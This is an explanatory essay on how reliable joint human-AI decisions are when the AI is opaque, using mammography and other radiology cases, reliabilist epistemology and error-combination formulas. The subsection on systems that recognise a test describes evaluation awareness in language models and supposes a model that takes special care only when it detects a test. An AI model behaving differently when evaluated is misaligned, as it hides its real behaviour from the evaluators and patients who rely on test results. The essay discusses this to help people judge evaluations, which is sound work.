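# Reliability of joint human-AI decisions when the AI is opaque

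## Joint decisions, reliability and opacity

A joint human-AI decision is one that a person and an AI system make together. Typically the system proposes an answer and the person decides after seeing it. Developers have built such systems for doctors, lenders and judges. For example, a radiologist checks a mammogram for signs of cancer, and an AI system labels the same image "suspicious" or "clear". The radiologist weighs the label against what she has seen, then writes and signs a report, and the hospital acts on it.

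*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) assigns a letter to each of the four quantities in this scene. X is the truth about whether the patient has cancer, H is the radiologist's own judgment, A is the AI's output, and F is the final decision in the signed report. Some rule turns H and A into F. The rule can be as simple as "always follow the AI", or it can be however the radiologist decides when the AI's label and the image seem to disagree.

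A *joint system* is the person, the AI and the fixed procedure that combines their judgments into one decision. The definition includes the procedure because it changes the result. The same radiologist with the same software forms a different joint system if the software's label appears before she looks instead of after, or if a second reader settles disagreements. If the label appears first, she may never form a separate judgment, H, which makes the AI's contribution hard to measure, although the patient's treatment depends only on the final decision, F.

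### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and calibration

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which a decision matches the truth. It can mislead when the disease is rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. A reader who clears every scan is 99% accurate but misses all 10 cancers. Medical researchers therefore split accuracy into two measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whose scans the reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whose scans the reader clears. The reader in this example has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

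Each of these measures applies equally to H, A and F, and reports of "the AI's accuracy" often leave unclear which one was measured. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of 105,934 women that measured F. Screening with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for standard double reading without AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures compare two whole procedures, so they do not show how well the software would have done by itself.

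*Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If well-calibrated software labels a hundred scans "80% likely to be cancer", about eighty should turn out to be cancer. A system can be fairly accurate but poorly calibrated. RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, covered 200 cases and 16 AI models. The models had to rate their confidence in each diagnosis and could answer "I don't know". The scoring deducted as many points for a confident error as it awarded for a confident correct answer. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy among the models but did not lead on this score. The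 score combines accuracy with confidence, so it does not measure calibration alone, but it does capture what matters to a radiologist who wants to use stated confidence to decide when to check a scan again.

### Why reliability is more than accuracy

*Reliability* is the tendency of a process to give correct or adequate results across the cases in which it is used. It is a disposition, like the fragility of glass. An accuracy figure is evidence of reliability, but sometimes poor evidence, because it covers only one set of scans, from particular machines, with a particular mix of easy and hard cases.

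Two AI systems could each mislabel 10 scans in 100 on the same dataset, one failing only on dense breast tissue and the other making errors with no pattern that anyone can find. At a clinic where most patients have dense tissue, the first system would do far worse than its test result suggests. But a radiologist who knows about this weakness can guard against it, which she can't do with the second system's errors because they could occur on any scan.

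In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of average success rates and borrow a remedy from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. They separate four properties: consistency (the same result when a task is repeated), robustness (stable performance when conditions change), predictability (confidence that tracks success) and safety (limits on how bad the failures are). To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the success rate $\hat{p}$ and compute $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. An AI agent that solves a task in four runs out of five scores 0.36. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability.

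This result should be applied to hospitals with caution, for two reasons. The tests covered customer service and general office-assistant tasks, so they bear on scan-reading software only by analogy. A diagnostic process also needs to be accurate as well as consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues deliberately keep their measures independent of raw accuracy, so an agent that fails a task on every run gets a perfect 1 for consistency on it.

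The choice of test cases is another source of error. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that rankings of AI agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and even the judge of the answers. Trials on new patients are the natural check, but they are scarce in radiology. By early December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved 1,357 AI-based medical devices, over three quarters of them for radiology. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that MIT researchers could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and only 0.3% of the radiology devices.

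### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude towards the AI, and *reliance* is acting on its output. They often go together, but a tired radiologist may sign off labels from software she distrusts, and another may trust the software and still overrule it on a particular scan.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, follows Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in separating performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. Within performance trust, he also distinguishes capability from reliability. A system is capable if it can do the task at all, and reliable if one can expect that capability at all times and under varied conditions. A radiologist who has watched the software find one very faint tumour has learned something about its capability but not much about its reliability.

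Only reliance changes F, so a questionnaire that shows rising trust among radiologists does not establish whether patients get better reports. Whether a radiologist's reliance on the label was appropriate for a given scan is a separate question, and researchers define appropriate reliance in several incompatible ways.

### Kinds of opacity

A component is *opaque* when the people who rely on it can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it turns one into the other. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in machine learning, which call for different remedies.

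Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. A company or a state knows how its system works but keeps the details secret, and disclosing them would remove the opacity. For example, Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when the FDA listed 211 further AI-enabled devices, it released summaries but omitted most of the information in the applications.

Disclosing an AI system's code would do little for a radiologist who cannot read code. Burrell calls this problem technical illiteracy, and the remedy is training or an expert who can read the code for her.

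Some opacity would remain even with full disclosure and full expertise, because it comes from the scale and form of the models. Training a neural network to label mammograms means adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs fit the example images. Nobody writes the rules, and no single weight need correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise, such as a ragged edge. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know why a particular scan got its label. Wood and Rebera (2026) add in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone could finish a full review of the old version.

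Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity in this sense is always relative to a person and a time. The label can be more opaque to the radiologist than to the engineer, and a secret system can become less opaque once its maker publishes the details.

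In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from their users' limitations. The philosopher Claus Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, so a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This graded version is easier to use in practice. Humphreys' "all" sets such a demanding standard for transparency that an ordinary MRI scanner is opaque to most of the doctors who use it, even though they are right to rely on its images.

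Opacity does not show that a process is unreliable. According to computational reliabilism, a good enough track record can justify believing the output of a process that nobody can follow. But opacity does make the radiologist's own job harder. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, an analysis for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) divides that job into understanding the output and evaluating it. If the software returns a score of 0.83, the radiologist must know the scale and the threshold for concern, which a manual can supply. She must also judge whether the score is right, which Barot says would in most cases require repeating the inference that produced it.

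### The radiologist is opaque too

Much of a radiologist's reasoning can't be inspected either. An experienced reader may see that a shadow is abnormal before she can explain why, and by Humphreys' definition that recognition is opaque to her colleagues and partly to herself. Wood and Rebera base their defence of human judgment on this feature. They argue that good practical judgment is hard to put into rules, and that if anyone could write the rules down, engineers would probably have coded them into the machine already. So a hospital that rejects an AI solely because nobody can follow its workings should explain why it accepts similar opacity in its radiologists.

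Part of the explanation is that a colleague can question her. He can ask what she saw at the edge of the lesion, point to another region and get an answer about this particular scan. Her account may be partly a reconstruction after the fact, but he can test it against the image. Users can also question some AI systems, but so far this has been less useful. Barot describes a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which a model chose the correct diagnosis at a high rate, sometimes higher than physicians, but often misread the image it was supposed to be reasoning from.

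People also fail in ways that other people recognise, such as when they are tired, distracted or overloaded, and hospitals can arrange shifts and second readings accordingly. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* gives average human error rates in diagnostic imaging of around 3% to 5%. In the same article, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that an AI that is more reliable than an expert on average will still make some errors that no human would make. The radiologist then has to find these rare errors among mostly correct labels, and her experience of how colleagues go wrong gives her little help.

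A radiologist can answer for her report, and Wood and Rebera count this among the reasons to keep people in such decisions. They also concede that a person formally in charge may lack the understanding, time or psychological freedom to step in. Accountability gives the radiologist a motive to be careful but does not enable her to see that a label is wrong. This is one reason to spread the responsibility, as Barot does, between the organisation that deploys a system and the designer who built it.

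### Why a good AI does not guarantee a good joint system

A more accurate AI does not always improve the final decisions. An invented example shows why, using two more terms. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that are followed by a right final decision. The *false override rate* is the share of the AI's right outputs that are followed by a wrong final decision.

Suppose a clinic reads 1,000 scans with an AI that mislabels 200 of them. The radiologist has learned to be wary of it. She catches 150 of the 200 errors and wrongly overrides 24 of the 800 correct labels, so 74 final reports are wrong. The clinic then buys a better AI that mislabels only 100 scans. After some weeks of seeing fewer errors, she stops looking closely. She catches 10 of the 100 errors and wrongly overrides 9 of the 900 correct labels, so 99 final reports are wrong. The accuracy of the reports falls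 from 92.6% to 90.1% even though the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

| | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors in 1,000 scans | 200 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 10% |
| False override rate | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong final reports | 74 | 99 |

Real data show that the benefit of a good AI can also be lost in the opposite way. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven clinical studies, including one in which 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. Each radiologist gave a first answer, saw the output of a simulated AI, and then made a final decision. The AI's help raised their accuracy only from 76% to 77%. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, so the radiologists would have done better by always following it.

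Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. The knee counts fit that explanation badly, because the radiologists still overrode the AI often. They kept their own answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and in 238 of the 284 where they were wrong and the AI was right. They stuck to their view almost regardless of who was right, and their overrides introduced more errors than they removed.

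Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish failures like this one, where the person misjudges when to rely on the AI, from cases where no choice could have helped much. If the AI is far more accurate than the radiologist and the two tend to miss the same tumours, she can add little however well she judges its labels. Better training or a better display might have improved the knee readings, but if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, one of them needs to be replaced.

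## Judging reliability without seeing inside

Campagner and colleagues needed only the AI's answers, the knee radiologists' answers and the correct diagnoses to tell that the radiologists would have done better by always following the AI. They did not need to know how the AI produced its answers. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieves pain, because they could see that it worked.

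Some philosophers argue that the same holds for opaque computer systems. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. People can find out from outside whether a process is reliable.
3. So a person can be justified in believing the output of an opaque process without inspecting how it works.

Most of the difficulty is in judging reliability from outside. A record of past cases can support the claim that a clinic's reports are right about 95% of the time, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that some disastrous error almost never happens.

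### Process reliabilism

In 1979, Alvin Goldman argued that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, he started by observing that perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to false ones. He proposed that beliefs of the first sort are justified because of this difference. In his formulation, a person's belief at a given time is justified if it results from a reliable belief-forming process. The process need not be infallible, but well over half of the beliefs it produces must be true. Goldman left the exact threshold vague.

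A process is reliable in the frequency sense if most of its actual results are true. To be reliable in the propensity sense, it must also tend to give true results in cases that have not come up. A fair coin that has landed heads five times in a row has a perfect frequency of heads but a propensity of only one half. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. A bad machine can also make a good cup by luck, but that cup is little evidence of how tomorrow's will turn out.

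Laurence BonJour objected to Goldman's principle with the case of Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. His belief seems to be justified under Goldman's principle, but many people feel that it isn't. Doctors at a hospital that installed an excellent AI without ever testing it would be in a similar position, because they would be following a reliable process with no grounds for thinking it reliable. Whatever the right verdict on Norman, a hospital choosing between systems needs both a reliable system and evidence that it is reliable.

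### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek developed their theory, *computational reliabilism*, for computer simulations, whose steps are too numerous for any person to check. Under this theory, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process. She doesn't have to follow the computation, but if she uses some method to show that the simulation is reliable, she must be able to give reasons for trusting that method.

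They describe four sources of such evidence:

- Verification and validation: verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis: researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. One group compared two very different simulations of how influenza spreads through Italy.
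- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the methods involved.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

Each source needs support from something else, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

Evidence of reliability can also be circular. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank in any other way. A hospital could make the same mistake by scoring its AI against radiologists' signed reports. If the radiologists usually follow the AI's label, their reports will usually match it even when both are wrong. Biopsies and later diagnoses are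 a better check because they do not depend on the label.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three families of *reliability indicators*. The first, technical performance, includes accuracy, error rates and tolerance of new conditions. The second, scientific fit, concerns whether the system uses the concepts and knowledge of its field properly. The third is social and covers the debate, testing and replication through which a community accepts or rejects a system.

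Durán's main example shows why he requires more than accuracy. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang used about 1,850 ID photos to train a neural network to separate people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC, so given one photo from each group, it would rank the pair correctly about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was more than memorisation. Durán argues that however accurate the network is, its output cannot justify believing that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, not on facial features such as mouth shape.

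This verdict is in tension with Goldman's principle, which would seem to justify believing the network if it tended to be right about new people. Durán's case is stronger if we treat the network's poor fit with accepted science as evidence about how it will perform in future. No accepted theory explains why faces should reveal convictions, so the network has probably picked up something peculiar to this set of photos. Durán doubts that its accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set.

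### Reliability of the pair

A patient sees only the final report, F, not the AI's label or the radiologist's private opinion. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, therefore apply computational reliabilism to the person and the AI together. They treat the pair, working under a fixed procedure, as one process that repeats with each case. On their account, a patient, manager or regulator is justified in accepting the pair's output if and only if a reliable interaction between the two produced it.

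They carry over the same three families of indicators. For a mammography clinic, the evidence might look like this:

| Family | What it covers | Evidence at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Accuracy of the final decisions, including for subgroups, and whether people correct the AI's errors | Final reports checked against biopsies, with separate results for dense tissue |
| Fit with the domain's standards | Whether the task, the inputs and the validation suit the field | The AI predicts cancer itself, and not whether an earlier doctor ordered a biopsy |
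| Social and institutional practice | Training, monitoring, accountability and control of updates | Radiologists learn the AI's known weaknesses and hear about each new version |

*Complementarity* belongs to the performance family. A joint system achieves it when it is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. This happens less often than designers hope. Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it is evidence of the pair's reliability but not what that reliability consists in.

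Complementarity, where a human-AI pair outperforms both the person and the AI alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI never made a mistake, no pair could outperform it, but a radiologist who always followed it would still produce perfectly reliable reports. A person who is right 55% of the time and an AI that is right 58% of the time might reach 61% together, which is complementarity, but they would still be wrong in 39 cases out of 100.

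A human-AI pair can also be more reliable than its AI. Ferrario and colleagues imagine Jack, a mathematics student who uses a free chatbot that often makes plausible mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations, tries edge cases and checks the answers against his textbook. A classmate has some reason to accept Jack's checked answers, but would have little reason to accept the chatbot's directly. Ferrario and colleagues still rate the pair's overall reliability as low, because nobody has validated the chatbot for mathematics and no institution backs the arrangement.

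They also want assessors to count the cost of any improvement. If $L_H$, $L_A$ and $L_F$ are the error rates of the person, the AI and the final decisions, the net gain is

$$\min(L_H, L_A) - L_F - \lambda c$$

where $c$ is the cost of working together and $\lambda$ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution considers worthwhile. Suppose the radiologist alone would misread 80 scans in 1,000, the AI alone 60, and the pair 50. The pair avoids 10 errors compared with the AI. If this takes 20 extra hours of the radiologist's time, the clinic avoids one error for every two hours of work and must decide whether that is a good use of her time.

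Alvarado objects to computational reliabilism on the grounds that a system's internal features matter for justification and that errors are hard to diagnose from outside. Ferrario and colleagues reply that inspection may count as one contribution among others, and that monitoring and clear routes for escalating doubtful cases should help people find errors and act on them. This reply is reasonable for errors common enough for monitoring to reveal, but weaker for a rare error that is catastrophic the first time it occurs. Ferrario and colleagues also give no general weights for the indicators, so two careful assessors could disagree about how reliable the same clinic is.

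### Which cases does the record cover?

A track record covers some class of cases, and every new case belongs to many classes. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. In a standard example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. The process that led to his belief could be described as "perception", "vision" or "seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon", and each may have a different success rate.

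The reliability of a radiologist's report on a scan can be estimated from different groups of past cases. Suppose her clinic's reports have been 95% accurate overall, but only 80% accurate for women with dense breast tissue. For a patient with dense tissue, the lower figure is clearly more relevant. But the patient may also be under 45, and the clinic may have scanned her on a machine it bought last month. The more closely the past cases have to match hers, the fewer there are, until the clinic has none.

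Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose the class. James Beebe suggests starting with everything the same information-processing method handles, then narrowing the class until no further division would change the success rate. This is a sensible aim for a hospital, which should split its results by tissue type if that affects accuracy and ignore the day of the week if it doesn't. But the hospital can only test divisions somebody has thought of, and with an opaque system it may not know which features matter. Goldman replies that people often judge reliability well without settling the question. Someone who watches a basketball player sink more than 80% of her shots can conclude that her technique is fairly reliable without being able to describe it. His reply is strongest when conditions stay the same, for example when she keeps shooting from the same places.

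The cases an AI handles may also change. Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, although some claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgment. This disagreement shows that the American results could not simply be carried over to other countries, though it does not prove that the system was wrong. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be only *locally* reliable.

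### Two systems with the same record

Two AI systems could classify the same 1,000 mammograms and make the same 50 mistakes while relying on different features of the images. One might respond to the shape and density of the tissue, and the other to a faint mark that one scanner leaves in the corner of its images. The mark would help predict cancer in this set because the scanner is in a referral clinic where family doctors send women who have found a lump, and nearly all the women with cancer were scanned there.

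Nobody could tell the two systems apart using the record alone. Then the hospital replaces the old scanner, and the mark disappears. The system that responds to tissue works as before, but the other now clears every scan, including those that show cancer.

A supporter of the propensity reading can say that the second system was never reliable, because it would have failed as soon as the scanner changed. This reply preserves the link between reliability and justification, but it undermines the premise that people can tell from outside whether a system is reliable, since two systems with very different propensities produced identical evidence.

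More varied testing could have told the two systems apart. If the hospital had scanned the same women on two machines, the second system's labels would have changed with the machine. But somebody would first have had to suspect the scanner, which is only one of many possible shortcuts, such as the patient's age, the exposure setting and the file format. A record gathered at several hospitals gives better protection than one of the same size from a single hospital, because a shortcut that works in one place will often fail in another.

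### Systems that recognise a test

Testing is less informative if a system behaves differently during a test. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the standard laboratory test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. The cars had excellent test results but emitted far more pollution on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving, so a test that resembled normal use was enough to reveal it without inspecting the software.

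Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour into the software on purpose. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, may be able to tell tests from real use without anyone having intended it, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured it by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, than on ordinary chats.

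These figures are from 2025, and newer models may be better at the task. The researchers also measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked. A model that can do this might not do it unprompted, or might do it and behave no differently. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and this text can mention that they may be in a test, but it may not include everything that affects the answer.

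An AI may behave differently when it recognises a test, and this weakens its track record in a way that more trials of the same kind cannot repair. If a hospital tests a language model on 1,000 invented patient histories, and the model recognises 900 of them as invented and takes special care with those, only the other 100 show how it will behave with patients. The hospital does not know which 100 they are. Testing the model on real records hidden among its routine work would give much better evidence. The problem is smaller for ordinary mammogram software, which receives an image and little information about why, but it also applies to the radiologist, who may well read more carefully when she knows that researchers will score her answers.

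### How much a clean record can prove

Even a perfect test on representative cases leaves some uncertainty about how often a system fails. Suppose the chance of failure on each trial is $p$ and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance equal to 5%:

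$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% |
| 300,000 | about 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A system that fails more than 0.3% of the time would probably fail at least once in a thousand trials. A thousand trials without a failure therefore suggest that the true rate is below 0.3%, and it could be far lower. A single failure in the thousand raises this upper bound to nearly 0.5%. The bound for a particular class of cases depends on the number of trials in that class. If only 40 of the thousand scans came from women with dense tissue, the absence of failures shows only that the failure rate for such women is below about 7%.

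The formula applies to failures that should almost never happen, such as clearing a scan with a large and obvious tumour. It does not apply to ordinary mistakes, because no radiologist or AI reads 1,000 mammograms without an error. Most screened women do not have cancer, so their scans cannot test whether an obvious tumour would be missed. If 10 women in every 1,000 have cancer, a hospital must screen 100,000 women to get 1,000 relevant scans, even if every cancer is obvious.

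Safety engineers faced this problem long before they had neural networks to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. With ten copies, which is closer to what a budget allows, they would expect to wait more than 100,000 years.

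Fixing errors as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. Even if the improvement continued at the same pace, as they assumed, the programmers would have to remove 17 more bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

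The requirement is easier to meet for systems that make few decisions and that engineers can test quickly. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that handles one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need 1.3 years of testing. Mammogram software seems to be such a system. If it takes one second per scan, a hospital that knows the correct diagnoses could test it on 300,000 archived scans in under four days. But this would test only the AI. Testing the joint system on the same scans would take a radiologist 5,000 hours at one minute per scan, and by then the developer might have replaced the software.

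Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for some time without failing, they should expect roughly an even chance that it will run for the same length of time again. A year without a disaster in a joint system therefore gives little assurance about the next ten, unless people have other reasons to trust it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes the point that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by this kind of testing.

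### What inspection would add

Inspection can provide one of these other reasons, because it can rule out a failure without waiting to see whether it happens. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses. Durán lists poor validation, cryptic error messages and the lack of any backup safety mechanism among the causes. An engineer who inspected the design could have noticed the missing backup before the machine treated anyone, and recommended a device that physically blocks the beam above a certain dose. Such a device would protect patients even from undiscovered software errors.

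Seeing inside an AI can also expose shortcuts. If an engineer could see that an AI was responding to the corner of an image, she would know which test to run next. In medicine, it sometimes gives experts reasons they can check. In 2020, researchers looked for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 using software from BenevolentAI, which identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The software's knowledge graph, a map of links between drugs, genes and diseases, showed which proteins the drug acts on and why this might keep the virus out of cells. Scientists could compare each link with published research. They still had to test the drug on patients, because a plausible mechanism does not show that a treatment works.

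Supporters of computational reliabilism reply that inspection also has limits. Durán and Formanek distinguish having *access* to the steps of a process from being able to *survey* them, which means checking them all in a finite time. An engineer can access every weight of a neural network but can't survey what the weights do together. Mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a conventional program, which no amount of testing can do. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems need such proofs, and that the proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with them in mind. Developers do not usually design large neural networks this way. It is also hard to define "looks like cancer" mathematically, so it is unclear what a proof would have to show.

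Experts can also be wrong about systems they have studied closely. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident rates are "so often wrong", and he does not attribute this to dishonesty. Inspection findings can also go out of date as quickly as a track record. Wood and Rebera note that some systems can rewrite their own programs during operation, so nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running.

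Inspection is more useful for finding particular faults than for certifying that none remain. One missing safety device or obvious shortcut is enough reason to withhold a system, but an engineer who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. A mammography clinic that cannot inspect its AI can instead limit the harm from an undetected fault. It could send every scan to a second radiologist who does not see the AI's label, so that a tumour would be missed only if both radiologists and the AI failed to detect it.

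## How human and AI errors combine

A clinic that pairs a radiologist with an AI hopes that each will catch what the other misses, as it would with two human readers. Whether this works depends on how many of the AI's errors the radiologist corrects and how many of its right answers she changes to wrong ones.

### The joint error formula

Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $c$ the catch rate and $w$ the false override rate. A final decision can be wrong in two ways. The AI may be wrong and the person may fail to correct it, which happens in a share $e(1-c)$ of all cases. Or the AI may be right and the person may still end up with a wrong answer, which happens in a share $(1-e)w$. Adding these gives

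$$\text{joint error} = e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

The AI alone would be wrong at rate $e$, so the pair beats the AI only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,w$$

In words, the person must rescue more cases than she spoils.

Suppose an AI mislabels 10% of 1,000 scans and the radiologist corrects 40% of its errors. She fixes 40 labels, so her review reduces total errors only if she wrongly changes fewer than 40 of the 900 correct labels, which means $w$ must be below about 4.4%. If the AI mislabels only 1% of the scans and she still corrects 40% of its errors, she fixes 4 labels and must wrongly change fewer than 4 of the 990 correct ones, so $w$ must be below about 0.4%.

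Dividing both sides of the inequality by $(1-e)$ and by $w$, and then by $e/(1-e)$, gives another way to see this:

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. The radiologist has to be that many times more likely to overturn a wrong label than a right one.

| AI error rate | Highest tolerable $w$ if $c$ = 40% | How many times $c$ must exceed $w$ |
|---|---|---|
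| 20% | 10% | 4 |
| 10% | 4.4% | 9 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 999 |

The more accurate an AI is, the more precise a person's overrides must be to improve on it. If a radiologist corrects 40% of an AI's wrong labels and wrongly changes 2% of its correct ones, she improves on an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. Together they make 78 errors per 1,000 scans, while the AI alone would make 100. If the hospital switches to an AI that is wrong 1% of the time and her rates stay the same, together they make about 26 errors, while the AI alone would make 10. Patients get fewer wrong labels than they did with the old AI, but they would get fewer still if she accepted every label from the new one.

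The formula can also be written as $w + e(1-c-w)$, so if her habits stay the same, even a perfect AI ($e = 0$) leaves her with a joint error rate of $w$.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used an early version of this formula for software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. They considered only women with cancer, so the only possible failure was a missed tumour. They split the reader's misses into those where the software had marked the tumour and those where it had not. Splitting the error rate this way lets assessors put in new values and predict what would happen with different software or different patients. This is useful because cancer is usually far more common in trials than in the screened population, where fewer than 1% of women have it. But readers may behave differently when cancers are rare,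 so a value of $c$ or $w$ measured in a trial may be wrong for the clinic.

Both rates are also averages over many readers and cases. Earlier studies of mammography software had concluded that on average it either helped or made no difference. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) report that the software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others. They also suggest how improving the software could make $w$ worse. Software that finds more tumours usually marks more harmless spots too. Checking those marks takes time and attention, and a hurried reader may then miss a tumour that the software marked.

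### Errors that fall on the same cases

The catch rate depends heavily on whether the person and the AI tend to err on the same cases. Two judges make *independent* errors if knowing that one was wrong doesn't change the probability that the other was. Their errors are *conditionally* independent if this holds once some further fact is fixed, and the choice of fact matters a great deal.

Suppose a reader and a piece of software examine mammograms separately. On any particular mammogram, neither one's result can influence the other's, so their errors are independent given that mammogram. It is tempting to conclude that their errors are independent overall, but that doesn't follow, because a faint tumour is hard for both of them. Strigini and colleagues write the chance that both miss a tumour as

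$$P(\text{both miss}) = P_M P_H + \operatorname{cov}(P_M, P_H)$$

Here $P_M$ and $P_H$ are the software's and the reader's chances of missing a case. The first term uses their averages over all cases, and the covariance measures how much they vary together from case to case.

For example, suppose the reader and the software each miss the tumours in 20% of 1,000 mammograms that have them. Each has a 2% chance of missing a tumour on half of the mammograms and a 38% chance on the other half.

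| Which tumours are hard | Covariance | Tumours that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern: a 20% chance of a miss on every tumour | 0 | 40 |
| The same half is hard for both | +0.0324 | about 72 |
| The half that is hard for one is easy for the other | −0.0324 | about 8 |

The individual error rates are the same in every row. A hospital choosing between two AI systems could therefore do better with the less accurate one, if that system's errors are mostly on cases the hospital's radiologists read well.

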